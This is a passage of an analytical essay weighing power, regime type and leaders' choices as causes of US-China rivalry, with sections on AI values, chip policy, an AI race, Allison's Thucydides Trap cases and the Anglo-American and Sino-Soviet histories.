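Jie Dalei of Peking University thinks ideology often becomes a problem after relations have worsened for other reasons. In *The emerging ideological security dilemma between China and the U.S.* (2020), he argues that ideology's influence depends on whether the two countries have a strategic reason to cooperate and whether China is developing in the way Americans hope. In a longer Chinese version, *意识形态与中美战略竞争* (2020), he calls the strategic relationship the more important of the two.

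Both conditions were good in the early 1980s. The two countries had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and Americans were enthusiastic about China's economic reforms. The share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 21 per cent before the two governments established diplomatic relations to 70 per cent in the mid-1980s, according to Gallup polls that Jie cites, although China remained a one-party state throughout.

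His best evidence is when ideological disputes grew and when they faded. Disputes over China's birth control policy and Tibet grew in the late 1980s, before the Tiananmen Square crackdown of June 1989. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was then improving relations with both China and the United States, and they needed each other less. After the crackdown, ideology dominated the relationship for several years. In 1993 President Clinton tied China's trade privileges to its human rights record, though he found the link unworkable within about a year. In 1995 China defeated a resolution criticizing it at a United Nations human rights meeting by a single vote. Ideological disputes faded again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Washington wanted Chinese help against terrorism, and returned in force after 2017.

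The late 1990s fit less well with the idea that strategy comes first. The Soviet Union was gone and the campaign against terrorism had not begun, so China and the United States had no strong strategic reason to cooperate. Yet relations improved, and Clinton supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in the hope that it would advance political freedom there. Jie can explain this with his other condition, American hopes for China, but those hopes were about its regime, so his account is partly a regime explanation too. In 1989–91 and again around 2017, strategic relations and American hopes worsened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

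American politicians also have a reason to stress ideology even where power is the main cause of rivalry. Brands and Cooper recommend emphasising values because American voters care more about the threat to democratic principles than about the balance of power in the Taiwan Strait. They add that countries beyond the reach of China's armed forces would have little reason to care who won a pure contest for power. If they are right, we should expect leaders to talk about freedom whatever is driving the rivalry, so their speeches are poor evidence of its cause.

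Jie calls the present situation an *ideological security dilemma*. Each government mainly wants to protect its own political system, but its defensive steps look like attacks to the other. Ideological steps are even harder to interpret than military ones. When Xi praises China's path of development, he may only be justifying the Party's rule to Chinese citizens, but foreigners may hear an invitation to copy it.

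Jie's claim that China is on the defensive is also his government's position. But Sung-Min Cho, who traced the ideological competition from 1991 to 2024, reached a similar conclusion. He found that democratising China was not a central goal of American policy, and that China did not aim to actively export authoritarianism. Beijing nevertheless believed that Washington wanted regime change and responded by promoting the "China model" more assertively. This made Americans more afraid that authoritarianism was spreading, and they took countermeasures.

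If Jie and Cho are right, ideology is partly an effect of the rivalry, but it can cause further rivalry once each side starts reacting to the other. Better strategic relations would then reduce American hostility, as they did in the 1970s, but might do less to reduce the Party's fear. The Party drafted Document No. 9 when Washington still officially favoured engagement, although Jie notes that each government already distrusted the other's long-term intentions.

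### Values in AI systems

AI gives both governments a new reason to worry about the spread of ideas. People ask AI systems about history, law and politics, and developers can train a system to favour some answers and refuse to give others. If one country's systems became standard around the world, its government might influence what people elsewhere read and believe. Some people, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, want the United States and other democracies to stay ahead partly because they fear what autocracies would do with powerful AI.

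Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute in Washington reports in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that Chinese regulations require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", which he takes to mean adherence to the Party's view of history and morality. Such rules stem partly from domestic fears. Zeng (2025) found in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind and about the security of its regime, and that China responded by regulating generative AI. A chatbot that explained the case for an independent judiciary to Chinese users who asked would be spreading ideas that Document No. 9 told officials to resist.

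A rule of this kind can therefore begin as a defensive measure and still alarm foreigners. The Party wants to control what Chinese citizens read. But if a Chinese company offers the same model abroad, users in Kenya or Brazil may get answers designed to satisfy Chinese regulators, and Americans may see this as an attempt to export the Party's ideology.

The requirement shows what the Chinese government wants, but Drexel gives no measurements of how far models comply or whether their answers change anyone's mind. Companies that download a Chinese model can often retrain it, which may remove some of the values its developers put in.

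Drexel writes that American leaders agree AI will affect the balance of power with China but disagree about how to make AI advance American values. Some assume those values will spread by themselves if the United States gets far enough ahead. Others want companies to build democratic values into their products and sell them around the world. A smaller group hopes to shape international rules for AI, as the United States did for nuclear technology.

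Drexel thinks all three approaches have some merit but that Washington focuses far too much on getting ahead. Chinese companies tend to trail American ones by only months, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. American engineers designed the early internet to resist central control, but China turned its own part of it into a system of surveillance and censorship. We should therefore not expect AI to carry American values abroad just because Americans built it. Drexel also complains that the United States has no clear idea of what democratic AI should be for, and wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to develop one.

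### Exporting technology or doctrine

One objection to the "authoritarian AI" argument is that China sells technology without trying to spread its ideology. Since 2017 its government has said it will neither import foreign models of government nor export its own. Caixin Global's *The Strategic Significance of Preventing a China-US Ideological Rivalry* (2020) says this policy has made international cooperation easier. Jie adds that the Party defends its system by saying that no model suits every country, so it could not consistently tell others to copy China's.

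*The Ideology Trap*, an article in the journal International Security, distinguishes between whether an ideology claims to be right for everyone and how widely a state promotes it. Soviet communism claimed to be the future of all humanity. If China's leaders claim only that their system is right for China, then comparisons with the Cold War exaggerate the ideological threat.

China does sell tools that help governments control their citizens. One count that Jie cites in his Chinese article found that China had sold surveillance equipment to at least 18 countries and that representatives of 36 countries had attended Chinese training on managing public opinion. Jie regards these as ordinary, mutually beneficial dealings that Americans have given an ideological meaning. That is plausible for the cameras, which police forces in democracies also buy, but less convincing for the training, because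 teaching officials to manage public opinion comes close to teaching a method of government.

Lindsey Ford replies in *Refocusing the China debate* that it may not matter much whether Beijing has a plan to export its system. The United States shaped the international order after 1945 by building institutions and setting rules, without a master plan. If many countries adopt Chinese equipment and technical standards, their norms may shift in China's direction even if Beijing never set out to convert them.

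Ford's reply keeps the concern about authoritarian AI but weakens its connection to regime type. Democracies can also restrict speech and sell tools of repression. Ford notes that India shut down the internet in Kashmir, and Drexel writes that American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance system. How a country uses a face-recognition system depends heavily on its own courts and police, wherever the system was made.

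The argument also only partly supports racing to build the most capable model. Drexel warns that cheap Chinese models could outcompete slightly better American ones around the world. The United States could then lead in capability while Chinese systems reached more users. Lower prices and limits on the sale of surveillance tools might do more for democratic norms than a few extra months' lead in capability.

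### What this means for restraint

If regimes cause the rivalry, an agreement to slow AI down would be especially hard to verify. American analysts would doubt any figures China published about its AI projects, and a Party that suspects foreign organisations of infiltration would hesitate to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

But the Party's insecurity also gives it a reason of its own to keep AI under control, since a system that escaped human control would escape the Party's too. It regulated chatbots without a treaty with Washington. Those rules show that it will restrict AI to protect its power, but not that it will restrict the most dangerous capabilities. A model could avoid every forbidden political subject and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

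Ideological hostility need not prevent agreements, as the 1972 treaty on missile defences showed. Brands and Cooper, who want the United States to stress its values, think it can still cooperate with China in selected areas. The Lowy Institute warns, however, that no accommodation with China will last if it ignores the Party's ideological insecurity. If so, a deal on AI might need to cover political uses as well as military ones. For example, the United States could promise not to use AI to spread political material inside China, in return for a similar promise from China about American elections. Each side would find the other's promise hard to check, but the deal would address fears of political interference, which limits on chips or weapons would not.

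## The view that rivalry is a product of choices

Two countries can come to treat each other very differently within a few years, even if their regimes stay the same and their relative power changes little. Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, counts more than 90 official channels of communication between China and the United States under President Obama. By the later part of Trump's first term, none of them worked. Biden's administration restored nearly 20. Yan gave these figures in a November 2024 speech, which Jia translated in *Yan Xuetong predicts Trump & China-U.S. competition*. China was a one-party state throughout, and the balance of power changed far more slowly than the number of channels.

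Scholars who stress choices generally accept that a rising China and the United States would compete, but they deny that the competition had to become this hostile or centre on military power and technology.

### The replies to Mearsheimer

Foreign Affairs printed four replies to Mearsheimer's 2021 article, along with his answer, in *A Rival of America's Making?* (Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues, 2022). The four writers disagree with him for different reasons.

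John Ikenberry, a liberal theorist at Princeton, concedes that trade did not make China freer, but says the main purpose of American policy was always to build a world order led by the United States and its allies. He considers that policy a success because the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30 per cent in the early 1980s to almost 60 per cent in the 2000s. He thinks the mistake was to admit China on easy terms. During the Cold War, countries had to accept liberal principles to get Western protection and access to Western markets, but afterwards China could trade without accepting them.

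Ikenberry also doubts that the United States could have contained China in the 1990s. He argues that voters would have found the policy immoral, allies would not have joined it, and China would have grown anyway, with more grievances. He adds that even realists were not thinking about China then. A leaked 1992 Pentagon report named Germany and Japan as the likely future challengers. The report also supports Mearsheimer's view, since it shows American planners worrying about two friendly democracies because of their power.

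Mearsheimer answers that Ikenberry cannot call containment politically impossible and also describe American policy as a mix of containment and engagement. He thinks leaders committed to realism could have won support for slowing China's growth, so the outcome again depends on what leaders believed. Ikenberry, too, does not attribute the rivalry to choices alone. He calls the two countries "hegemonic rivals with antagonistic visions of world order", which sounds more like Friedberg's view.

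Nathan accepts Mearsheimer's realism but thinks Mearsheimer overestimates China. Several of China's ethnic minorities are severely alienated from Beijing and live in strategic borderlands. Its neighbours include seven of the world's 15 most populous countries, and it has fought five of its neighbours in the past 80 years. It also faces five powerful rivals: the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia. Nathan therefore expects China to threaten important American interests but not America's existence. He warns that exaggerating the danger creates panic in both countries and makes a serious problem harder to manage.

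Mearsheimer replies that China has only one great-power rival, the United States. He leaves out the European Union because it is not a single state, thinks India and Japan are too weak, and regards Russia as friendly to Beijing. He expects China to use automation to make up for its ageing population. If he is right, Beijing has an economic reason, unrelated to the United States, to want advanced AI.

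Susan Thornton, a former American diplomat, writes mainly about war, which she considers exceedingly unlikely. Five restraints would all have to fail at once: diplomacy, pressure from other countries, economic ties, American public opinion and military deterrence. But the restraints could fail together, which weakens her argument. A crisis that ended diplomacy would probably also damage trade and turn American opinion against China. Mearsheimer points out that he also called war unlikely, and that important trading partners have fought each other before.

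Sun Zhe, a Chinese scholar at Columbia University, comes closest to saying that the rivalry itself was a choice. He describes a debate inside China between those who think Washington is determined to contain the country and those who still hope for productive relations. In 2022 he thought most mainstream advisers wanted a more accommodating policy. He credits engagement with creating a large middle class that prefers negotiation, and expects this class to lose influence if relations become more hostile. An American hard line could then strengthen the Chinese officials who favour confrontation.

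Sun also finds a tension in Mearsheimer's advice. If rules of conduct and strong forces can prevent a war, then wise leaders can avoid the worst outcome, and structure alone does not decide the future. Mearsheimer accepts this about war, but insists that intense security competition is inescapable and that the pressures of anarchy override domestic debates in both countries. He and Sun therefore agree that leaders can affect how dangerous the rivalry becomes, but disagree about whether leaders could have prevented it.

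### Rudd's managed competition

Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who has studied China for most of his life, starts from much the same position in *The Avoidable War* (2022). He thinks competition between China and the United States is inevitable but war is not. He sketches ten possible futures, half of which end in military confrontation.

Rudd's proposal, "managed strategic competition", has three parts. The two governments would first tell each other privately which actions they would treat as intolerable, above all over Taiwan, and agree to avoid them. They would then compete openly in everything else, including military strength, the economy, technology and ideas. Finally, they would leave room to cooperate where their interests coincide, as on climate change. Each government would have to believe that the other would rather avoid a war, and to watch what it does, but would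 not have to trust its intentions.

The plan works best when technological competition is harmless or even useful, as in a race to build better batteries. It fits AI less well. If hurrying to build advanced AI is itself dangerous, it needs limits that open competition would not impose. Governments could still move the most dangerous AI work into the first part of the plan, alongside Taiwan, but a training run inside a data centre is harder to detect than a warship crossing a line at sea.

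### What China says it wants

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, argue that Washington has misjudged China's aims. They drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Their main sources were People's Daily, the Communist Party's leading newspaper; Qiushi, a magazine that sets out Party policy; and speeches by senior officials. They used computer-assisted text analysis to track the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

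They conclude that China is a *status quo power*, a state broadly content with the existing order. Its aims are clear and limited, and concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. Almost every major issue it cares about today goes back at least to the nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty. If so, China's aims have stayed much the same while its power has grown enormously, which Mearsheimer's theory would not predict.

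*What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a summary for Foreign Affairs, reports that the phrase about the rising East, which American officials often quote as a sign of ambition, had appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles. In 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, the dominant theme was cooperation. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers also found no stated wish to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

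They cite China's conduct as evidence. In the 1960s China gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and more than 500 square kilometres nearby to settle its border with North Korea. It signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000, and it makes no claim to almost four million square kilometres that the Qing once ruled. But China made these concessions when it was much weaker than it is now, so they are weaker evidence of how a strong China behaves. China has shown no sign of trying to reopen the Vietnamese treaties since, which is better evidence.

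The article drew heavy criticism. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the data show what China says it wants, which may differ from what it actually wants. The article had already addressed this objection by pointing out that China teaches the same messages in primary schools, so these are at least the beliefs it wants its citizens to hold. Gruffydd-Jones answers that leaders need not share the beliefs they teach. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article from Beijing, offers a better defence: once a government has taught its people that China does not seek hegemony, it suffers politically if it visibly contradicts itself. The damage may be limited, though, since the Party denounced American imperialism for two decades and then welcomed Nixon.

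A reader commenting on the newsletter pointed out that states rarely announce a bid for dominance. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere". We would therefore expect peaceful language from Beijing whether or not it had larger ambitions, so such language is weak evidence of its intentions.

Another problem with counting words is that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, as Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall note in a letter published in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). A search for speeches that name the country will miss many of the hostile ones and make Xi look friendlier than he is. The close reading of 290 speeches is less affected, since a person can recognise a euphemism.

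Another letter in the same set objects that even if China's goals have not changed, it takes more risks as its capabilities grow, and it has clashed openly with its neighbours. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* describes Chinese leaders as believing that their goals are constant and that only their methods have changed, in response to American policy. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know whether China's methods changed when its forces grew or when American policy changed, but both the growth and the policy change have happened since 2017.

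Kang and his co-authors are more convincing when they show that "China wants to replace the United States" needs more proof than it usually gets. If they are right about China's aims, coming second to China in AI would be less dangerous for the United States than many in Washington assume. Taiwan would remain an exception, because Kang and his co-authors say China will not compromise on it, and better AI might help China take the island by force.

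### The Chinese positions

Yan is a realist too, but he gives leaders a larger role than Mearsheimer does. The two held their third debate at Tsinghua on 10 October 2024, after earlier ones in 2013 and 2019, as Mearsheimer recounts in *jjm vs yan xuetong at tsinghua*. In 2019 they agreed that America's attempt to spread liberalism was finished but disagreed about why. Liu (2019) reports in *What shaped international configuration?* that Yan stressed leadership.

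Seven weeks after the 2024 debate, Yan told a finance conference that technology had replaced ideology as the main driver of great-power rivalry. He said Trump and Biden shared the core goal of American strategy, which was to stop China from narrowing the technological gap. Like Mearsheimer, he thinks the change of president mattered little. But he thinks the outcome of the rivalry will depend heavily on which government reforms itself more effectively at home. He also considers a proxy war unlikely, because it would not advance either side's technology or make it less dependent on the other's.

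Yan predicted that Trump would close all the channels Biden had reopened, that fewer would replace them, and that relations would go "from bad to worse". Trump has since met Xi repeatedly, and the two governments have agreed to a dialogue on AI. Yan underestimated how much a single leader could change the relationship, although his theory stresses leadership.

During the same visit, Mearsheimer gave his side in a Global Times interview, *John Mearsheimer says he hopes future China-US ties could prove him wrong* (Liu, Zhao and Yang, 2024). He said neither country was the "bad guy", since any two very powerful states will come to fear each other. AI would not change this, he said, because states would still live in anarchy. But he thought AI could significantly change how they compete, as nuclear weapons had, and he hoped leaders would find diplomatic solutions to the crises he expects. On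 this view, leaders can still decide a good deal about AI, even if they cannot end the rivalry.

Xi has denied for years that China and the United States are destined to fight. In Seattle in 2015, he said that there was no such thing as the Thucydides Trap, but that great powers might create one through repeated miscalculation. Zhang and Jia (2024) report in *Graham Allison's speech at CCG* that the Chinese side again called the trap "not inevitable" at a meeting with American business leaders and scholars in March 2024.

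When Xi met Biden in Peru in November 2024, he named four red lines that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development. Beijing treats American technology controls as an attack on its right to development. On Xi's terms, then, the two countries can avoid the Thucydides trap if the United States stops trying to hold back China's technology, and the United States is to blame if they don't.

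Beijing benefits from this position. It reassures neighbours who fear having to choose a side, and it makes American restrictions look like a mistake rather than a natural response to Chinese power. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) promoted the study by Kang, Wong and Chan soon after it appeared. Yet Beijing also benefits from the work of Mearsheimer, who thinks the rivalry is inevitable. RSIS's *John Mearsheimer in China* (2024), a commentary from Singapore, notes that his criticism of American policy supports China's claim that the United States is containing it. An argument's usefulness to Beijing and its popularity there don't show whether it is right.

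### How groups inflate a threat

If rivalry depends on choices, we need to know why governments would make it worse than it has to be. Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia, gave an influential answer in *Myths of Empire* (1991), where he tried to explain why great powers often expand so aggressively that they unite other countries against them.

Confrontation brings large gains to a few groups, such as armed services and arms makers, and spreads the burden thinly across everyone else. These groups therefore have more reason to organise than the public does. They also tend to know more about the threat, so their claims are hard for others to check. Usually no single group is strong enough to set policy, so several support each other's aims, and the resulting policy can be more aggressive than any of them wanted.

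Snyder's best-known example is Germany before 1914. The navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, which antagonised Britain, while the landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. Each group backed the other's programme, and Germany ended up with two powerful enemies. Snyder thought such bargains most dangerous where a few organised interests share power, and less so in democracies, where the voters harmed by them have more say.

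Democracies can still exaggerate threats. In the late 1950s, American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a few intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead. Joseph Nye (2020), who worked on Asia policy in Clinton's Pentagon, saw a similar danger in American attitudes to China. In *The Rise of China*, he thought the United States had strong advantages but that "hysteria" could make it use them badly.

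Snyder's mechanism fits AI well. The companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, know more about them than most officials do. A company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation benefits if officials believe China is about to overtake it. Some of the people who warn of an AI race have such interests. In China, chipmakers that want state money benefit from fear that the US will cut off supplies.

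But other groups gain from good relations. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, and American farmers want to sell it food. Snyder's theory predicts an inflated threat only if the groups that gain from confrontation are better organised or better informed than those that gain from good relations. People who benefit from warning of a threat are also sometimes right about it. The satellites settled the dispute over the missile gap because they gave the government evidence that did not depend on the air force's guesses. Independent measurements of Chinese AI could settle claims about a race in the same way.

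### How talk of a race can start one

*Constructivist* scholars think that states act on shared ideas about who their friends and enemies are, and that these ideas can change. One of them, Alexander Wendt, observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. Anarchy is the same in both cases, and the British weapons are more powerful, but Americans see the two countries differently after decades of alliance with one and hostility with the other.

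On this view, governments can help create a competition through the name they give it. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that once officials call AI development an arms race, the term affects budgets, military plans and industrial policy. The other country sees the new spending and responds, which seems to confirm that there was a race all along.

The thesis also distinguishes three kinds of race. A *latent* race is over resources such as chips, computing power and skilled people. A *conventional* race is over weapons that armed forces can use. In an *existential* race, governments believe that their nation or regime may not survive defeat. The thesis finds that latent races are the most closely associated with paths to war, and it classes the AI competition as mainly latent. It also argues that an existential race can give rivals a reason to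 cooperate. That might happen if both governments feared the technology itself, but if each feared only that the other would win, they would more likely speed up development.

In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Minran Liu of the University of Queensland describes how people can keep assuming that China is hostile whatever the evidence. If we assume that China wants to dominate Asia, its military growth and its fear of containment both look like proof. Steps to contain it then lead it to arm further, which looks like more proof. Liu thinks Australia should prepare for the worst without assuming it, and asks people who fear China to say what evidence would change their minds.

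The history of engagement is a problem for this argument. In 1995 Nye warned that if the United States treated China as an enemy, enmity would become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Washington took his advice for two decades, and China became a rival anyway. Matt Pottinger, who served in the first Trump White House, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired a congressional committee on China, both favour a tough policy. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, they stress that Beijing felt an existential threat even while American policy was largely welcoming. They are probably right that kinder words would not have removed the Party's fear. But China still traded and negotiated with the United States throughout those decades, so the fear did not dictate its policy.

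Describing the rivalry differently would also leave each side's chips and weapons unchanged. A government that stopped saying "arms race" would still have to worry if its rival's AI could disable its power grid. The constructivist argument is strongest where capabilities are uncertain, because officials then rely more on what they already believe about the other side.

### What each view predicts

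The view that rivalry is a product of choices can fit almost any outcome, since someone decides almost everything a government does. To be testable, it has to predict that policy will vary with who holds office, who lobbies them and what the other side did last, even if the balance of power and the regimes stay the same.

Such a test can be hard to apply, as US chip policy shows. The United States approved sales of the H200 chip in December 2025 and restricted remote access to advanced chips eleven months later, under the same president. Someone who stresses choices would cite these two decisions, while a realist would call them changes of tactics within a steady effort to stay ahead. A realist would find it much harder to explain a change that lasts for decades than one that a government reverses within a year.

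All three views allow for some agreements between enemies but differ on which ones will last, so agreements are a poor test of the views unless we look at their terms.

| | If power drives rivalry | If regimes drive rivalry | If choices drive rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two powerful states with similar governments | They still fear each other and compete for security. Two democracies do so as well. | Two democracies may quarrel over trade but have little fear of war. | The outcome varies with their leaders, domestic lobbies and past dealings. |
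| Technology of allies | The leading state holds back an ally that might become a serious rival. | It treats a democratic ally much more gently than an equally capable autocracy. | Similar allies get different treatment, depending on lobbying and bargaining. |
| Changes of policy without changes of power | These are small or short-lived, and policy soon returns to the balance of power. | Large changes follow a change of regime, or of beliefs about the other regime. | Large changes can follow an election, a crisis or a negotiation, and can last. |
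| Agreements between enemies | They last only if neither side loses ground and each can check the other. | They are narrow and fragile while the regimes distrust each other. | Leaders can widen them over time, and one success makes the next easier. |

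## What earlier shifts of power show

China has been a one-party state throughout its rise, so its rivalry with the United States cannot show by itself whether power or type of government matters more. Earlier cases can help because some rising states were governed much like the state they were overtaking, and some states changed their type of government or their main enemy.

### Allison's sixteen cases

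Graham Allison's project at Harvard looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* describes 16, and Allison counts 12 of them as ending in war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990.

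The researchers started from well-known general histories and noted each case in which historians described competition between a rising and a ruling power. Where accounts differed, they followed the *New Cambridge Modern History*. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* acknowledges that they had no fixed measure of power, because scholars have not agreed on one. They argue that selection bias does not arise because they tried to include every case rather than a sample.

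That defence works only if someone else using the same rules would produce the same list. In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania (2021) objects that Allison never says how large or how fast a shift in power has to be. He asks why Germany's growing influence inside the European Union counts as a case, while America's replacement of France in Southeast Asia does not. The project's website lists 14 more candidates, seven of which ended in war. Adding them would give 19 wars in 30 cases. Only one of the seven cases from the second half of the twentieth century onwards led to war.

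The extra cases weaken the statistical evidence that war is more likely than peace. If the two were equally likely, we would see 12 or more wars in 16 cases about 4 per cent of the time, and 19 or more in 30 cases about 10 per cent of the time. Only the first result passes the usual 5 per cent test. Allison replies that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not build a data set for statisticians. But he has also written that, judging by the historical record, war between the United States and China is "more likely than not".

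A bigger problem for our question is that the researchers looked for cases of competition, so all 16 pairs were rivals. We can use the list to estimate how often rivals fought, but not how often a rising power became a rival. Hanania compares this to finding the most aggressive people in a bar, counting their fights, and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. A list of all rising powers would include Japan in the 1980s, which alarmed American manufacturers without challenging the United States militarily. Students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project suggest measuring the quality of relations between the two states, not just whether they went to war.

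Scholars also dispute individual cases. Allison treats the First World War mainly as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers, replies in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020) that their naval race was basically over by 1912 and that Germany mainly feared Russia. Allison does discuss that fear, so the war may still fit his pattern, but with Germany as the power afraid of being overtaken. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017), a hostile review, cites two eminent classicists against his reading of Thucydides. If they are right, the trap is misnamed, but the modern cases are unaffected.

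Allison does not sort his cases by regime, but none of the 12 wars was between two established democracies. Two of the four peaceful cases involved states that were at least largely democratic, Britain and the United States in one and Germany, Britain and France in the other. This is what the regime view predicts, but two cases are very few, and in the second all three countries belonged to the same American-led alliance. Similar governments also did not prevent the first Anglo-Dutch War, which began in 1652, when England and the Netherlands were both Protestant republics.

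### Britain and the United States, 1895–1914

In 1895, more than 20 years after the American economy had overtaken Britain's, the United States insisted that Britain accept arbitration in a border dispute with Venezuela. The prospect of war caused a panic on the New York Stock Exchange, and in January 1896 the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become "something more than a possibility".

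Mearsheimer's theory implies that Britain should have tried to stop the United States from dominating its region. Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced the United States to a manageable size. But Britain accepted arbitration, and then gave way over the future Panama Canal and the Alaskan border. By the end of 1903 it had accepted American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere and received nothing in return, according to a historian quoted by the Belfer Center. The British navy aimed to match the next two largest fleets combined, but it quietly stopped including the American fleet in that comparison.

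The regime view predicts this outcome, since both countries had elected governments and liberal economies. Some power transition theorists similarly argue that the United States was satisfied with the British-led order, partly because the two countries had common institutions, and that this made its growth less alarming. But their institutions were also similar in 1861, when the two countries nearly went to war after an American warship stopped a British mail ship and seized two Confederate envoys. Since the similarity already existed then, it cannot explain why relations later improved. A defender of the regime view could answer that Britain had since become more democratic by extending the vote in 1867 and 1884.

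Fear of Germany explains Britain's later concessions better than its first, because Britain accepted arbitration over Venezuela before Germany passed its first major naval law in 1898. Levy thinks Germany was already the greater threat by the time of the Venezuelan crisis, and the Kaiser did start a second quarrel during it by sending a telegram congratulating the Boers in South Africa on defeating a British-led raid. But a German battle fleet across the North Sea gave Britain a much stronger reason to make friends elsewhere than the telegram did.

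British officials mostly explained their caution toward the United States in terms of power. In 1901 the minister in charge of the navy wrote that the Americans could gradually build a larger fleet than Britain's if they chose to pay for it, and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. In 1904 the navy's professional head thought that a war with them would end in "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" for Britain. American strength was a good reason to avoid war, but it could also have made Britain fear the United States most. Britain feared Germany more, although Germany's economy was smaller than America's.

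Distance can explain this, since Germany was close enough to threaten Britain itself. Germany's political system may also have mattered. The National Interest's *China and America* (2015) compares British views of Germany before 1914 to American views of China today, and argues that in both cases the rival's political system raised doubts about its ambitions and trustworthiness. The Doughboy Foundation's *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War* disagrees, describing the First World War as a war between liberal states with similar societies. Germany had an elected parliament, but its chancellor answered to the emperor, so scholars can classify it as liberal or not. If they do so only after seeing whom it fought, the case is weak evidence about the effect of political systems.

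Whatever the cause, this case contradicts the strict claim that rivalry between a rising and a leading power is unavoidable. Britain and the United States came close to war in 1895 and were on good terms within ten years, even though the United States kept growing. A realist can still argue that Britain was unusually free to give way. It had no possible allies against the United States in the Western Hemisphere and could give up its position there without endangering itself at home.

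The United States has capable allies in Asia, so it has less reason to give way to China than Britain had to give way to the United States. But like Britain, it is separated from the rising power by an ocean. Friedberg uses the British case to argue that Americans could accept a democratic China's leadership in East Asia. That argument depends on shared institutions having been much of the reason Britain gave way. If distance and the threat from Germany were reason enough, the case is weak evidence about what Chinese democracy would change.

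### China and the Soviet Union

The People's Republic of China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in February 1950. In March 1969 their soldiers fought on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and for several months a larger war seemed possible.

China and the Soviet Union fell out despite sharing an official doctrine, which anyone who expects such governments to get along has to explain. On the power view, they fell out because they were large, heavily armed neighbours with a very long border, and each could threaten the other more directly than the United States could invade either. The power view also predicts that a leading state will withhold technology from an ally that might become a rival. In 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to give China a sample atomic bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew more than a thousand technical advisers. China still tested its own bomb in 1964, so the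 Soviet Union's refusal to share the most important military technology of the time did not prevent its ally from getting it.

But the power view doesn't easily explain China's side of the split. The United States was stronger than the Soviet Union, had fought China in Korea and was protecting Taiwan. A Chinese government that cared mainly about the balance of power would have had good reason to keep its only strong ally. Mao Zedong instead spent most of the 1960s on bad terms with both superpowers.

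Doctrine explains some of this. In 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and called for peaceful coexistence with the West. Mao came to see these positions as a betrayal of communism, and the attack on Stalin's personal rule was awkward for him because he governed in a similar way. Someone who holds the regime view can therefore say that the two parties no longer shared a doctrine when they became enemies. The timing fits this explanation, since the doctrinal dispute began four years before the advisers left and 13 years before the border fighting.

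This defense is risky, though, because almost any two governments disagree about something. If we decide that their ideologies were far apart only after they quarrel, the theory can never be proved wrong. The case does show that having similar regimes is not enough for peace, but it isn't direct evidence against the democratic peace, which makes no prediction about relations between dictatorships.

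### The United States and China after 1972

The border fighting helped bring about the 1972 opening between the United States and China, the case that best fits the power view. The two governments were about as far apart ideologically as any in the world, and people who think rivalry comes from the type of regime would not have expected them to side with each other against Moscow.

Technology policy changed accordingly. From about 1980, American equipment in western China monitored Soviet missile tests, and in 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the export-control category that covered friendly countries. The United States was selling China more sensitive technology than before, even though the Communist Party was still in charge. This is evidence against the idea that Washington withholds technology simply because it dislikes a government. But China was also poor and technologically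 far behind, so selling to it was much less risky than it would be today.

Defenders of the regime view can say that ideology makes states enemies unless they face a more urgent threat. In *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, Haas (2021) argues that whether such states join forces against a common threat also partly depends on how vulnerable each regime is to ideological change at home and how their ideologies differ. China's low vulnerability may help explain its rapprochement with the United States in 1972. Few American books, broadcasts or visitors reached Chinese citizens then, so Mao had less reason than his successors to fear that a closer relationship would spread American ideas.

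Without a condition like this, the power view predicts too many alliances. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Nazi Germany, and a pact would have left them much better off by 1941. They failed to agree on one, partly because they distrusted each other.

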